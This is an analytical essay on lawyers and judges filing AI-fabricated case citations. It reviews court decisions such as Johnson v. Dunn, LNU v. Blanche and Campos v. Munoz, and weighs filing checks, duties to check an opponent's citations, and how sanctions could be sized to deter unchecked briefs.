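In June 2025, the Divisional Court in London ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister acting against a London council had cited five nonexistent cases. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators.

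It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and the profession's leaders, such as managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise). In future hearings of this kind, judges would ask whether those leaders had met their responsibilities.

That warning may do more than a later penalty, because accountability tends to work best when people expect it. A managing partner who expects a judge to ask how the firm checks citations has a reason to find out now. But the court did not specify the measures, so she might prepare only a list of training sessions. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its AI guidance later in 2025, but the court had already said that guidance alone was insufficient.

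### Training people or changing the filing step

Training and memos inform staff, while other remedies change the steps required before a document leaves the office. Blocking unauthorised tools falls between the two. It can keep a lawyer from using a risky tool at work, but she can still file a brief without reading the cases. Buchalter, a law firm whose lawyer had used AI in a brief, told a court that it blocked certain unauthorised tools and would educate its staff further.

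Judges have also had to change their own offices' procedures. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, wrote to the courts' administrative office about an order from his chambers that contained errors. According to Particle News' *Federal Judges Say Staff Used ChatGPT, Perplexity in Withdrawn, Error-Filled Orders*, a law clerk had used an AI tool for the draft, which went out before the usual review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

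A firm can also refuse to file anything until the check is complete. *Template Operational Policy Citation Checking*, from Clearbrief, a company that sells checking software, has someone run a final check on the day of filing and record it. The person who files the document may proceed "only after confirming all documentation is complete".

| Measure | Example | Can an unread brief still go out? |
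|---|---|---|
| Training and circulated orders | Webb's firm after *Hill* | Yes |
| Further training on the staff handbook | Milber Makris | Yes |
| Blocking some AI tools | Buchalter | Yes |
| A paralegal's check of every citation | The order in *Ringer* | Only if the paralegal skips it too |
| A second review with copies of the cases | Wingate | Only if the reviewer ignores the copies |
| A hold until the check is on record | Clearbrief | Only if someone fakes the record or the filer ignores the hold |

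A hold on filing can stop more bad citations than training does, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm files 1,000 briefs a year, and 50 of them each contain one bad citation. Its lawyers check 80% of briefs and find 90% of the bad citations in those they check. They miss the ten in unchecked briefs and four of the other 40, so 14 reach a court. If training raises the catch rate to 95%, 12 reach a court. If a hold on filing instead raises the share of briefs checked to 98%, about six do.

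Training could also persuade people to check more often, but the evidence for that is weak. Explaining their errors to Skitka's students helped somewhat, but ordering them to verify did not help significantly. Kevins wrote that education was the best way to prevent misconduct, but the lawyers in several of these cases already knew enough. Patterson said he knew the risks of AI and had deliberately avoided it. In *Mavy*, the contractor had confirmed receiving a warning about invented cases.

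Filing holds have even less direct evidence behind them. Neither the order in *Ringer* nor Wingate's new procedure has a published before-and-after error rate, and nobody appears to have compared law firms that use a hold with firms that don't. The case for holds rests mostly on how these errors happened. In *Mattox*, *Ringer* and *Mavy*, someone skipped a check that would have found the errors, and a hold makes it harder to skip one unnoticed.

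The details of a hold could still undermine it. If a paralegal has to fill in a form and telephone the partner to flag a citation, but can approve it with one click, she will probably flag fewer, as Beck and colleagues' participants did when rejecting took extra work. It would be better to put the extra work on approval by requiring the marked passage for every citation.

A firm also needs a way to lift the hold, because a missed deadline can hurt a client more than a wrong page number can. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers, for example, may have had very little time to prepare their emergency motion. The firm could let a named partner release an unchecked brief, as long as somebody checks it the next day and corrects any errors with the court. If partners do this every week, the hold no longer ensures that briefs are checked before filing.

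### Malpractice insurance

Insurers could give managers another reason to introduce such checks, but it is unclear how many now require verification as a condition of cover. Malpractice policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so insurers worry mainly about claims by clients. In *Mattox*, for example, Robertson struck all 11 filings and gave the plaintiffs 60 days to file verified replacements or have their case dismissed. Clients who lost a case that way might well sue their lawyers.

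An insurer would learn more by choosing three of a firm's recent briefs and asking for the marked sources behind them than by asking only whether the firm had an AI policy. Sullivan & Cromwell and Milber Makris could both have truthfully said that they had one.

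## Catching work that was not checked

After a brief is filed, opposing lawyers and the judge's staff can still look up its citations. A lawyer who expects this has more reason to check the cited cases herself before filing.

### Who finds the fakes

Opposing lawyers found the fake cases in *Mata*, *Mattox* and Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion, while judges found the errors in *Noland*, *Mavy* and *Ringer*. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing counsel often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes discover them. Charlotin's database can't show the exact share found by each, because its entries, as Vaquill describes them, list the court, the type of party, the AI tool, the errors and the outcome, but not who noticed the errors. Pfefferkorn's study of 114 American cases for Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, doesn't settle the question either, because she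 included cases whether opposing counsel or the court had identified the errors.

A researcher could read 200 of the orders, chosen at random, and estimate the opponents' share to within about seven percentage points. But that would cover only errors that somebody noticed. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (2026), a federal judge in Kansas warned a self-represented man about AI without establishing whether his brief contained any fakes. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software, which found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. To estimate how many errors everyone misses, somebody would have to run a random sample of filings through similar software and confirm each flag by hand.

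Opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations, since one fake case can discredit a whole brief. But Eugene Volokh's *Obligation to "Cite-Check … the Cases Cited by the Other Side"* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains why they sometimes don't check, or don't report the errors they find. They may not want to seem needlessly critical when the citation concerns a side issue or they think they have already won the argument. Listing the other side's errors also costs the client money, especially if it requires an extra filing.

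People without lawyers face a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues point out that the federal courts' records system charges by the page and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Free databases are more likely to lack obscure cases than famous ones. In Canada, by contrast, a tribunal could tell a party that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search on CanLII.

Sometimes a judge finds fake cases that neither side's lawyers caught. According to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, the judge in *Withers* discovered them in both sides' filings when she reviewed them. A lawyer who has not read the cases in her own brief is unlikely to read the ones in her opponent's. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases, and ten misrepresented ones, while preparing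 for the hearing. One of the judges, Hector LaSalle, asked the other side's lawyer why that side had not raised the errors.

### *Nuvola v. Wright* and other warnings

In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a landlord-tenant dispute in Minneapolis, Frederic Knaak gave an AI program real cases he had researched himself and expected it to cite them in his brief. He did not check the result, which cited several cases that do not exist. According to Hennepin County District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board* (2025), Judge Laurie Miller found them after the hearing, when she looked up the key cases by hand to see whether she agreed with each side's reading of them.

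The opposing lawyer, John Braun, had not reviewed Knaak's cases. He told Miller he had thought it unnecessary because he had the winning argument. Miller did deny Knaak's motion, ruling that the arbitration agreement he relied on did not cover the dispute. But she found Braun's failure to check the cases troubling and wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases. She added that lawyers on both sides must do "a basic cite-check" of each other's authorities, though she named no rule that requires it. She fined Knaak $1,000 but did not sanction Braun, because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

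Other judges have issued similar warnings. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal judge in Texas wrote that the city could have flagged the other side's fictitious citations but did not deserve a sanction for staying silent. Judge Sharion Aycock quoted this passage in *Billups* in December 2025 and said that from then on she expected all parties to be diligent in flagging AI misuse.

In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found two nonexistent cases and an imaginary quotation in an immigrant's brief. The court wrote that the government lawyers' failure to catch them "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" (*Dec v. Mullin*, FindLaw). EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) notes that this remark may be dicta, a comment that was not needed for the decision and does not bind later judges.

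The errors in *Dec* appeared in the section on the standard of review, which neither side disputed. Lawyers tend to read most closely the parts of a brief they disagree with, so they can easily miss a fake case on a point that everyone accepts. The fake case may not change the result, but it takes up the judges' time. The Seventh Circuit complained that it had to track down the false citations and seek explanations, which it called "a case within a case".

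### *Campos v. Munoz*

In *Campos v. Munoz*, a California appeal decided in March 2026, a man lost an argument because his own lawyer had passed along fake cases cited by his opponent's lawyer. The State Bar of California's course materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, reprint the opinion. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog after his domestic partnership with Leslie Munoz ended. Munoz's cousin Roxanne Bonar, who represented her for free, wrote to Torres's lawyer citing *Marriage of Twigg* and a 1995 decision, *Marriage of Teegarden*. Neither case exists, although there is a 1986 *Teegarden* about spousal support. *Twigg* came from an article on Reddit about pet custody.

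Munoz also cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the family court. Torres filed a reply but did not point out that the case was fake. After the court commissioner ruled against Torres, his lawyer had to draft the order. She cited both fake cases in it, and the commissioner signed it.

Torres argued on appeal that the order was invalid because it relied on invented law. The appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error and might have affected how the commissioner weighed the evidence. But it held that Torres had forfeited the argument, because his lawyer had written the fake cases into the order and never objected to them. The argument might otherwise have won Torres a new hearing, since a Georgia appeals court had reversed an order over fake cases in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025).

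*Campos* only partly supports a duty to check an opponent's brief, because Torres's lawyer had submitted a document containing the fake cases and *Noland* already required her to read them. Braun had repeated nothing from Knaak's brief and would have a better answer to a claim of forfeiture, though the California court also relied on the failure of Torres's lawyer to object. Torres also lost an argument that could have helped him see his dog, while Braun only received criticism from a judge.

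### Whether lawyers should have to check their opponents' citations

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, objects to punishing lawyers for missing an opponent's fake case. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, he argues that Rule 11 and the duty of candour concern what a lawyer signs or tells the court, and should not apply to those who have made no false statement. He says sanctioning lawyers "whose own submissions are accurate" is "somewhat of a slippery slope". A judge who fines a lawyer for missing a fake case could next fine her for not noticing that the opponent misread a real one, and then for trusting a quotation.

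April Dawson, a law school dean in North Carolina who follows these decisions, replies that lawyers already have this duty. They must represent their clients zealously, which includes carefully reading the cases their opponents rely on. A lawyer who does this will notice when a case does not exist.

The two disagree less than this suggests. Wilkinson accepts that lawyers can no longer check only the citations that look odd, and that a judge may deny a request from a lawyer who has not been diligent. Dawson expects courts to keep criticising opposing counsel but does not call for fines.

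Dawson's argument works best for cases that could decide the dispute. It works less well for *Nuvola*, where Braun didn't need the check to win and his client gained nothing from it. Requiring the check there means asking his client to pay for a service to the court, which seems reasonable if the service is small. Looking up 30 case names at a minute each takes half an hour, while reading all the cited pages could take most of a day and cost more than a small claim is worth. A duty to confirm that the opponent's cases exist would therefore be easier to defend than a duty to check everything said about them.

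Software makes unchecked work easier to catch. Miller and the Seventh Circuit both noted that lawyers can run whole briefs through commercial checking tools, and Miller added that they can do the same with an opponent's brief. Volokh cautions that someone must then examine each possible error the tool flags.

When lawyers miss fake cases in an opponent's filing, judges have mostly just warned them or denied them something they wanted, such as the legal fees in *Noland*. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* tells lawyers to expect more of this. Refusing fees gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations, but it also spares the lawyer who filed the fakes from paying those fees.

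### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges and their clerks can make the same mistakes, and in 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. One of them was Julien Neals of New Jersey. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him about an opinion of 30 June in a securities case. Three weeks after it came out, the defendants' lawyers had told Neals that it attributed statements to their clients that the clients had never made. The opinion also contained quotations that were not in the cited decisions and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases.

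Neals replied that his staff had released a draft through "human error" and that a law school intern had used ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Wingate, the other judge, first called the mistakes in his order "clerical" and later explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. "Clerical" was a mild word for the mistakes in these orders, which included misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case.

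Like Wingate's order, Neals's opinion went out before his office's usual review. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* calls this "premature docket entry". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Neals has since banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI and introduced several levels of review. Wingate's requirement to attach printed copies of the cited cases is the stronger safeguard because it does not depend on staff obeying a ban.

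The federal courts' guidance is looser than either judge's new procedures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that a task force had sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025. In it, the task force recommends that they independently verify all AI output and reminds them that they are accountable for work done with AI. The office called the guidance "general, non-technical suggestions" and said more permanent policies would follow. It also said it did not systematically track, at the national level, how often judges act against suspected AI misuse in filings.

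Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that "there are no standards right now" and that the 94 federal districts were each working things out on their own. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, he called courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI tools for judges and training judges to use them.

California went further in September 2025 with a new standard that judges who use AI should take reasonable steps to verify its output, including material that others prepare for them. But the appeals court in *Campos* noted that the standard seems to apply only when judges or their staff use AI. It would not have covered the commissioner, who signed an order a lawyer had written. The court recommended new rules on verifying citations, especially those in orders the parties draft.

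### Whether an outside check makes lawyers less careful

Bonar, the lawyer who introduced *Twigg*, told the appeals court that she had relied on it partly because it was in the trial court's official record, and she had assumed that the citations there "had already been vetted". Her account deserves some suspicion, since she had cited *Twigg* before the commissioner did and later supplied more false details about it. But other lawyers could easily make the same assumption, and the commissioner's signature had made a case from Reddit look more trustworthy even though nobody had looked it up.

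If courts made a clerk or a program check every filing, lawyers would have a similar excuse to relax, but also more reason to expect that somebody would notice a fake. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what happens after the checker finds an error. If the court's software quietly returns the brief for correction, a lawyer who skipped her own check loses only a few minutes and may start relying on the court to find her mistakes. If a clerk reports the fake to the judge, the lawyer has a reason to check the brief herself before filing it.

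Lerner and Tetlock's findings on accountability also support reporting errors to the judge. If a lawyer knows in advance that a clerk may ask her for the passage that supports any citation, she has a reason to find it before she files.

An outside check can reduce errors overall even if it makes lawyers somewhat lazier. Suppose a lawyer misses a share m of the errors in her drafts when there is no outside check, and the checker catches a share s of the errors she misses. Fewer errors get through with the check as long as her new miss rate stays below m/(1 − s). If she used to miss 20% and the checker catches 60%, her miss rate could rise to 50% before the check stopped reducing errors.

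This protection disappears for errors the checker does not look for. In an invented example, lawyers' drafts contain 50 nonexistent cases and 50 misrepresented ones, and the lawyers catch 80% of each, so 20 bad citations remain. A court then adds software that finds 90% of nonexistent cases but cannot tell whether a real case is misrepresented. If the lawyers stay as careful as before, 11 bad citations remain. If they relax and catch only half of each kind, about 28 remain, and 25 of those are misrepresented cases. A court that only looks up case names should therefore tell lawyers that passing the check does not mean their citations are sound.

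False alarms would be another problem. Liu and colleagues' results imply that even Claude Code, the most precise checker they tested, would wrongly flag nearly two citations in a brief with 30 sound ones. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could answer those flags in minutes, but a person without one might struggle to prove that a genuine case exists. The clerk should look up each flagged case in a commercial database before reporting anyone to the judge.

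## Choosing penalties that lead to checking

Once a clerk or an opponent has reported a fake citation, the judge has to decide how to penalize the lawyer. In several of the harshest cases so far, judges have punished lawyers more for lying about fake citations than for failing to check them. These penalties encourage lawyers to be honest after an error, but do less to make them read the cases they cite before filing.

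### From small fines to suspension

Most penalties have been small. Law professor Alberto Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, found fines of $250 to $7,500 in federal Rule 11 cases against lawyers. Guam Courts' *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026) fined a lawyer $1,500 for a filing in which at least 13 of the 31 citations were wrong. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees often cost much more. The largest fee order in Rodriguez's survey, $85,567.75, came from *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, in which a lawyer had misused AI in four related Florida cases.

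Penalties grew in early 2026. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes *Whiting v. City of Athens*, in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay more than $30,000 of their opponents' fees. Some judges have also barred lawyers from practising in their courts. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judge in *Withers* excluded the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years.

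### *Johnson v. Dunn*

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected small fines as inadequate. The law firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, against prisoner Frankie Johnson. In May 2025, the firm had filed two routine discovery motions that contained five false citations.

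William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, a partner named Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without looking any of them up. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors in these additions, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added, so a partner's work got less scrutiny than a junior's.

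William Lunsford led the practice group, and his name was on both motions. He reviewed only one of them. He "briefly scanned" it on a Sunday night and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes. He had looked mainly at the facts and the bold headings, because Reeves had already reviewed the draft. He expected whoever added a citation to have checked it, and said that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add one without checking it. Manasco found that he had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. Three hours after she ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, he asked to be excused from the hearing.

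Johnson's lawyers questioned the citations on 15 May, and the judge looked them up and issued her order the next day. On 19 May the Butler Snow lawyers admitted that the citations came from ChatGPT. Because they did not try to hide what had happened, the penalties were mostly for failing to check the citations, although Lunsford's request to skip the hearing counted against him.

As in *Hill*, Rule 11 did not cover these motions, and Manasco doubted that Alabama's rule on candour did either. She relied on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She found all three lawyers had been worse than reckless. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases.

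She gave several reasons for going beyond a fine. If fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She added that fines didn't reflect how serious it is to invent law, and meant little when a client kept the lawyer on. Alabama's Attorney General had told her he still wanted Lunsford. Removing Lunsford from the case took away work he would have kept if she had only fined him.

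Butler Snow also pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it, because doing so would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their cases. This is a good reason, since those lawyers are probably the least likely to look up a case.

Butler Snow itself received no penalty. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission and a full check before they used it for research. After the incident, it paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and Morgan Lewis found no more fakes. Butler Snow also promised that somebody would confirm every authority before filing. In *When AI Policies Fail*, retired judge Ralph Artigliere (2025) reads the decision as protecting firms that carry out AI policies in good faith.

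That protection gives managers a reason to write a policy and respond well to a scandal, but less reason to find out whether anyone follows the policy. In Lunsford's group, nobody had the job of checking a partner's additions. The same court was harder on a firm in March 2026. According to UIC Law Library, the court in *Rivera v. Triad Properties* suspended a lawyer from practising before it for three months, reprimanded him and his firm, removed both from the case and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees.

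### Penalties for the false account

In *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, mainly for what they said after filing. Law graduates without licences wrote their firm's briefs, and the two lawyers did not normally check the citations. One brief cited two cases that did not exist, and the government's lawyers did not point this out. Rounds found the errors while preparing for the hearing and told Sethi.

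Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors". He wanted to replace the fictitious *Eduardo v. Garland* with *Udo v. Garland*, a real case that did not support his main point. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It said that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they asked to correct the brief.

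Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod of the Fifth Circuit (2026) made a similar point in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Heather Hersh had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

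In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly filed fake citations and quotations and refused to explain them. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, three briefs filed over five months contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. When the fakes came to light, the lawyers offered only to file corrections if the other side asked for sanctions. The judge noted the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse" and fined him $15,500. He also dismissed the claims permanently, because the evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs had helped to produce the fakes.

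In March 2026 the judge added $94,704.38 for the defendants' fees and costs. *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the local counsel had to pay 15% of this, about $14,200, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case. The lead lawyer had to pay the rest. *Oregon AI Sanction* (Vaquill AI, 2026) puts the total of the two orders at $110,204.38 and describes the case as still ongoing in October.

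Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) explains that a federal judge had ordered her to produce four cases that her opponent could not find. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three different cases, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The fake cases were only part of the complaint, which covered five client matters. Two former clients, a couple, had also won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so the suspension is weak evidence of the usual penalty for a fake citation.

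Discipline can also follow a fine. A federal court in California fined Sepideh Ardestani $1,500 over a motion that cited nonexistent cases, which she had called "minor" and "typographical" errors. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the State Bar Court later suspended her for a year, of which she had to serve 30 days. In setting the penalty, the State Bar Court counted her lack of candour against her and her clean 14-year record in her favour.

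| Case | Main penalty | What the court punished |
|---|---|---|
| *Johnson* | Public reprimand and removal from the case | Mostly unchecked citations |
| *Couvrette* | $110,204.38 and dismissal of the claims | Repeated fakes, no remorse, and local counsel's inaction |
| *Fletcher* | $2,500 | Unchecked quotations and evasive answers |
| *LNU* | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Mostly the false account |
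| Ardestani | $1,500, then 30 days' suspension | Unchecked citations and lack of candour |
| Arleesha Wilson | Indefinite suspension | Dishonesty about fakes, and neglect of clients |

### What a fine is worth to a lawyer deciding whether to check

A simple calculation shows how small most fines are compared with the cost of checking. All of its inputs are assumptions, apart from the fine. A brief has 19 citations, each takes ten minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking the brief then costs her $950. If she skips the check, there is a 20% chance that the brief contains a fabrication and a 50% chance that somebody catches it, so she faces a 10% chance of a penalty. A fine of $1,001, like the one in *Hill*, has an expected cost of about $100. In general, checking saves her money only if

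fine > cost of checking / (chance of a fabrication × chance of getting caught)

which here is $950 / (0.2 × 0.5), or $9,500. Every fine in Rodriguez's range falls below that. The fee awards in *Mattox* and *ByoPlanet* were well above it.

The 20% figure is roughly the share of 19-citation briefs that would contain a fake citation at GPT-4o's false citation rate of 1.23%, if errors were independent. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, that share would rise to about 73%, and the break-even fine would fall to about $2,600.

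Looking up the 19 case names without reading the cases might take a minute each and cost $95 in total. A $1,001 fine gives the lawyer just enough reason to confirm that her cases exist, but far too little to read them. To make reading worthwhile, judges would also have to punish lawyers for misrepresenting real authorities, which is harder for an opponent to notice than citing invented ones.

Oregon's appeals court fines lawyers for each error. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that the court first used its schedule of fines in December 2025, when it fined a lawyer $2,000. The fine in *Couvrette*, which used the same formula, is consistent with $500 for each nonexistent case and $1,000 for each invented quotation (15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000). The schedule makes fines more predictable, but a $500 fine is too small to make a ten-minute check worth its $50 cost. With a 1.23% error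 rate and a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine for an unchecked citation is about $3.

### Why lawyers skip a check that would pay for itself

Including the risks to a lawyer's reputation and licence changes the result. If a sanctioned lawyer also loses $5,000 of future work on average, and one in 20 receives a suspension that costs $100,000, the average loss rises to $11,001 and the expected cost of skipping the check rises to $1,100. A lawyer who knew these odds would check. Many lawyers still don't, and the size of the penalty may do little to explain why.

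A lawyer acts on the risk she believes she is taking. If she thinks the draft has only a 1% chance of containing a fake, the same losses have an expected cost of $55. Lunsford probably thought the risk was close to zero, because he trusted Reeves. If a lawyer puts the chance at one in a thousand, even a $100,000 fine has an expected cost of only $50. Heavier fines would do little to change her mind, but finding an error in a colleague's draft might.

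The cost of checking also varies. On the evening of a deadline, three hours may be worth far more than $950, because losing them means filing late. A lawyer who bills by the hour may be able to charge the client for the check, while one working for a fixed fee must absorb the cost. The cost of checking is also immediate, whereas a penalty may come much later. Manasco ruled 11 weeks after the first bad motion, but the fine in *Hill* came about nine months after the letter.

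### Whether rising case counts prove that penalties fail

Manasco's remark about the number of cases is a common argument for heavier penalties. Rodriguez infers from the growing number of cases that current sanctions do not deter lawyers. Liu and colleagues cite an Indiana court that found lighter measures insufficient, and they describe sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied.

As with the local AI rule in the Eastern District of Texas, the count is weak evidence on its own, because AI use and detection have grown too. Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings triples, fear of sanctions halves the share of errors that lawyers miss, and opponents become 1.5 times as likely to notice the errors that remain. The number of cases would rise by a factor of 2.25 (3 × 0.5 × 1.5), even though sanctions had made lawyers more careful. Many entries in Charlotin's database also involve people without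 a lawyer, who have probably never heard of *Johnson*.

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, after some of the heaviest penalties. By the same argument, that fall would be evidence that the penalties worked, but Charlotin credits better models and tools.

Repeat offenders are better evidence that a mild response can fail. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case but did not fine her, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Kathleen Wilson, the Louisiana lawyer in *Withers*, also filed more fakes soon after explaining herself to a judge. But these examples don't show how often warnings fail, because judges have no reason to write about lawyers who start reading their cases after a warning.

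No published study appears to measure whether sanctions make lawyers check AI work more. Comparing lawyers who received heavy and light penalties would be misleading, because judges are harder on the worst offenders. Since many courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers could instead compare lawyers whose fake citations came before strict judges with those whose came before lenient ones, and look up the citations in both groups' filings over the next year. If the lawyers who faced strict judges filed fewer bad citations, harsher penalties probably helped. This would measure the effect on these lawyers, but not on others who read about their cases.

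### More certain or more severe

Rodriguez bases his proposals on deterrence theory, which holds that a penalty works better if it is certain, severe and swift. In the calculation above, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the fine. If software raised that chance from 50% to 95%, the break-even fine would drop from $9,500 to $5,000. If only one fabrication in ten were caught, the break-even fine would be $47,500.

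In practice, raising the chance of detection has advantages over raising the fine. A very large fine would ruin some lawyers for a mistake that most of their equally careless colleagues got away with. A court may also never collect it. Arleesha Wilson agreed to pay her $7,500 federal penalty at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

Better AI models also weaken any penalty that depends on an error. If the chance of a fabrication in a brief fell from 20% to 2%, the break-even fine would rise to $95,000. A court could avoid this by penalising the missing check itself. It could pick one brief in ten at random and demand the marked passages that the lawyer should have saved before filing. A lawyer who had not checked would then have a 10% chance of getting caught, and a $9,500 fine would be enough however good her AI tool was. Her trust in the draft would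 also give her no reason to dismiss the risk. The passages would need a reliable date, because otherwise she could mark them after the court picked her brief.

### Leniency for candour

A heavy penalty for lying affects what a lawyer does after she learns of an error. It has much less effect on whether she checks beforehand, because a careless lawyer can ignore the penalty if she expects to be honest when caught. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, another Oregon case that NWSidebar describes, a firm satisfied the court by promptly admitting two AI-generated fakes and taking remedial steps. A lawyer who read only that case and *LNU* might conclude that apologizing for an error is easier than spending three hours reading to prevent it.

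Courts still need to show some leniency, because otherwise lawyers who find their own errors would keep quiet. Suppose a lawyer discovers a fake after filing, there is a 50% chance that someone else will notice it, and the penalty for hiding it is $10,000. Staying silent would cost her $5,000 on average, so if she cares only about money, she will report the error only if admitting it costs less.

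A judge could encourage both checking and honesty by dropping the fine for a lawyer who admits an error but still making her pay for the time her opponent spent on it. The reduction should be larger for a lawyer who reports the error before anyone else notices it. Sethi and Rounds had the chance to do this because they knew about the two fictitious cases before the court asked about them. The lawyers in *Johnson* confessed only after the judge had looked for the cases herself. Their admission saved her from investigating where the citations came from, but it did not reveal that the cases were fake.

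Rovini lists remorse among the factors that usually determine the size of a sanction, along with prompt correction and whether the lawyer kept filing fakes after a warning. Remorse is harder to reward fairly than the other two because almost any lawyer facing a suspension can write an apology, while a judge can check the record for corrections and repeat filings.

### The case for proportionality

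Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) argue in *Reasonable or Overreach?* that the penalties in *Johnson* were too severe. Only Reeves knew that he had used ChatGPT, the lawyers quickly admitted fault, and the other side lost little beyond the time it spent on the citations. They compare *Johnson* with *In re Martin*, decided the same month, in which a bankruptcy lawyer who had filed AI fabrications was fined $5,500 and ordered to attend training. In *Lacey*, the special master ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise or name any individual lawyer.

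They propose that judges rate each case as high, medium or low on four points:

- the harm to the case and the courts
- how much each lawyer was to blame
- how quickly and fully the lawyers put things right
- how much deterrence the situation needs

If most ratings are low, the result would be corrections, fees or training, while several high ratings could justify removal from the case or suspension. Artigliere and Hamilton also quote Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who thinks many judges have overreacted and jokes that lawyers were "hallucinating well before AI".

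The framework would make penalties easier to predict, and it rightly accounts for each lawyer's role, but it gives too much weight to harm. Whether a fake citation changes a ruling depends mostly on who notices it, and the lawyer who skipped the check has little control over that. If judges reduce penalties when the harm is small, they lower the expected penalty for not checking.

Not knowing about the AI is also a weaker excuse than Artigliere and Hamilton suggest because, as Manasco noted, even a spot-check would have exposed the problem. It is fairer to say that Lunsford, who set the group's working habits, deserved a different penalty from Cranford, who followed them. Removing both from the case did not change those habits.

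Proportionality must also account for what lawyers can afford. In *Moulder v. Davis School*, Judge Ted Stewart (2026) cited an official note on Rule 11, which says that paying part of the other side's fees may be enough to deter people of modest means. A $1,001 fine could be a serious expense for a new sole practitioner but only a few hours' billing for a partner at a national firm.

### Limits on judges' powers

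Rule 11 limits punishment to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. Before asking a judge for sanctions, an opponent must give the lawyer 21 days to avoid the request by withdrawing the filing. A judge who acts without such a request can impose a fine but cannot award the opponent's legal fees under the rule. Some federal appeals courts also require conduct close to contempt of court before a judge can impose sanctions without a request.

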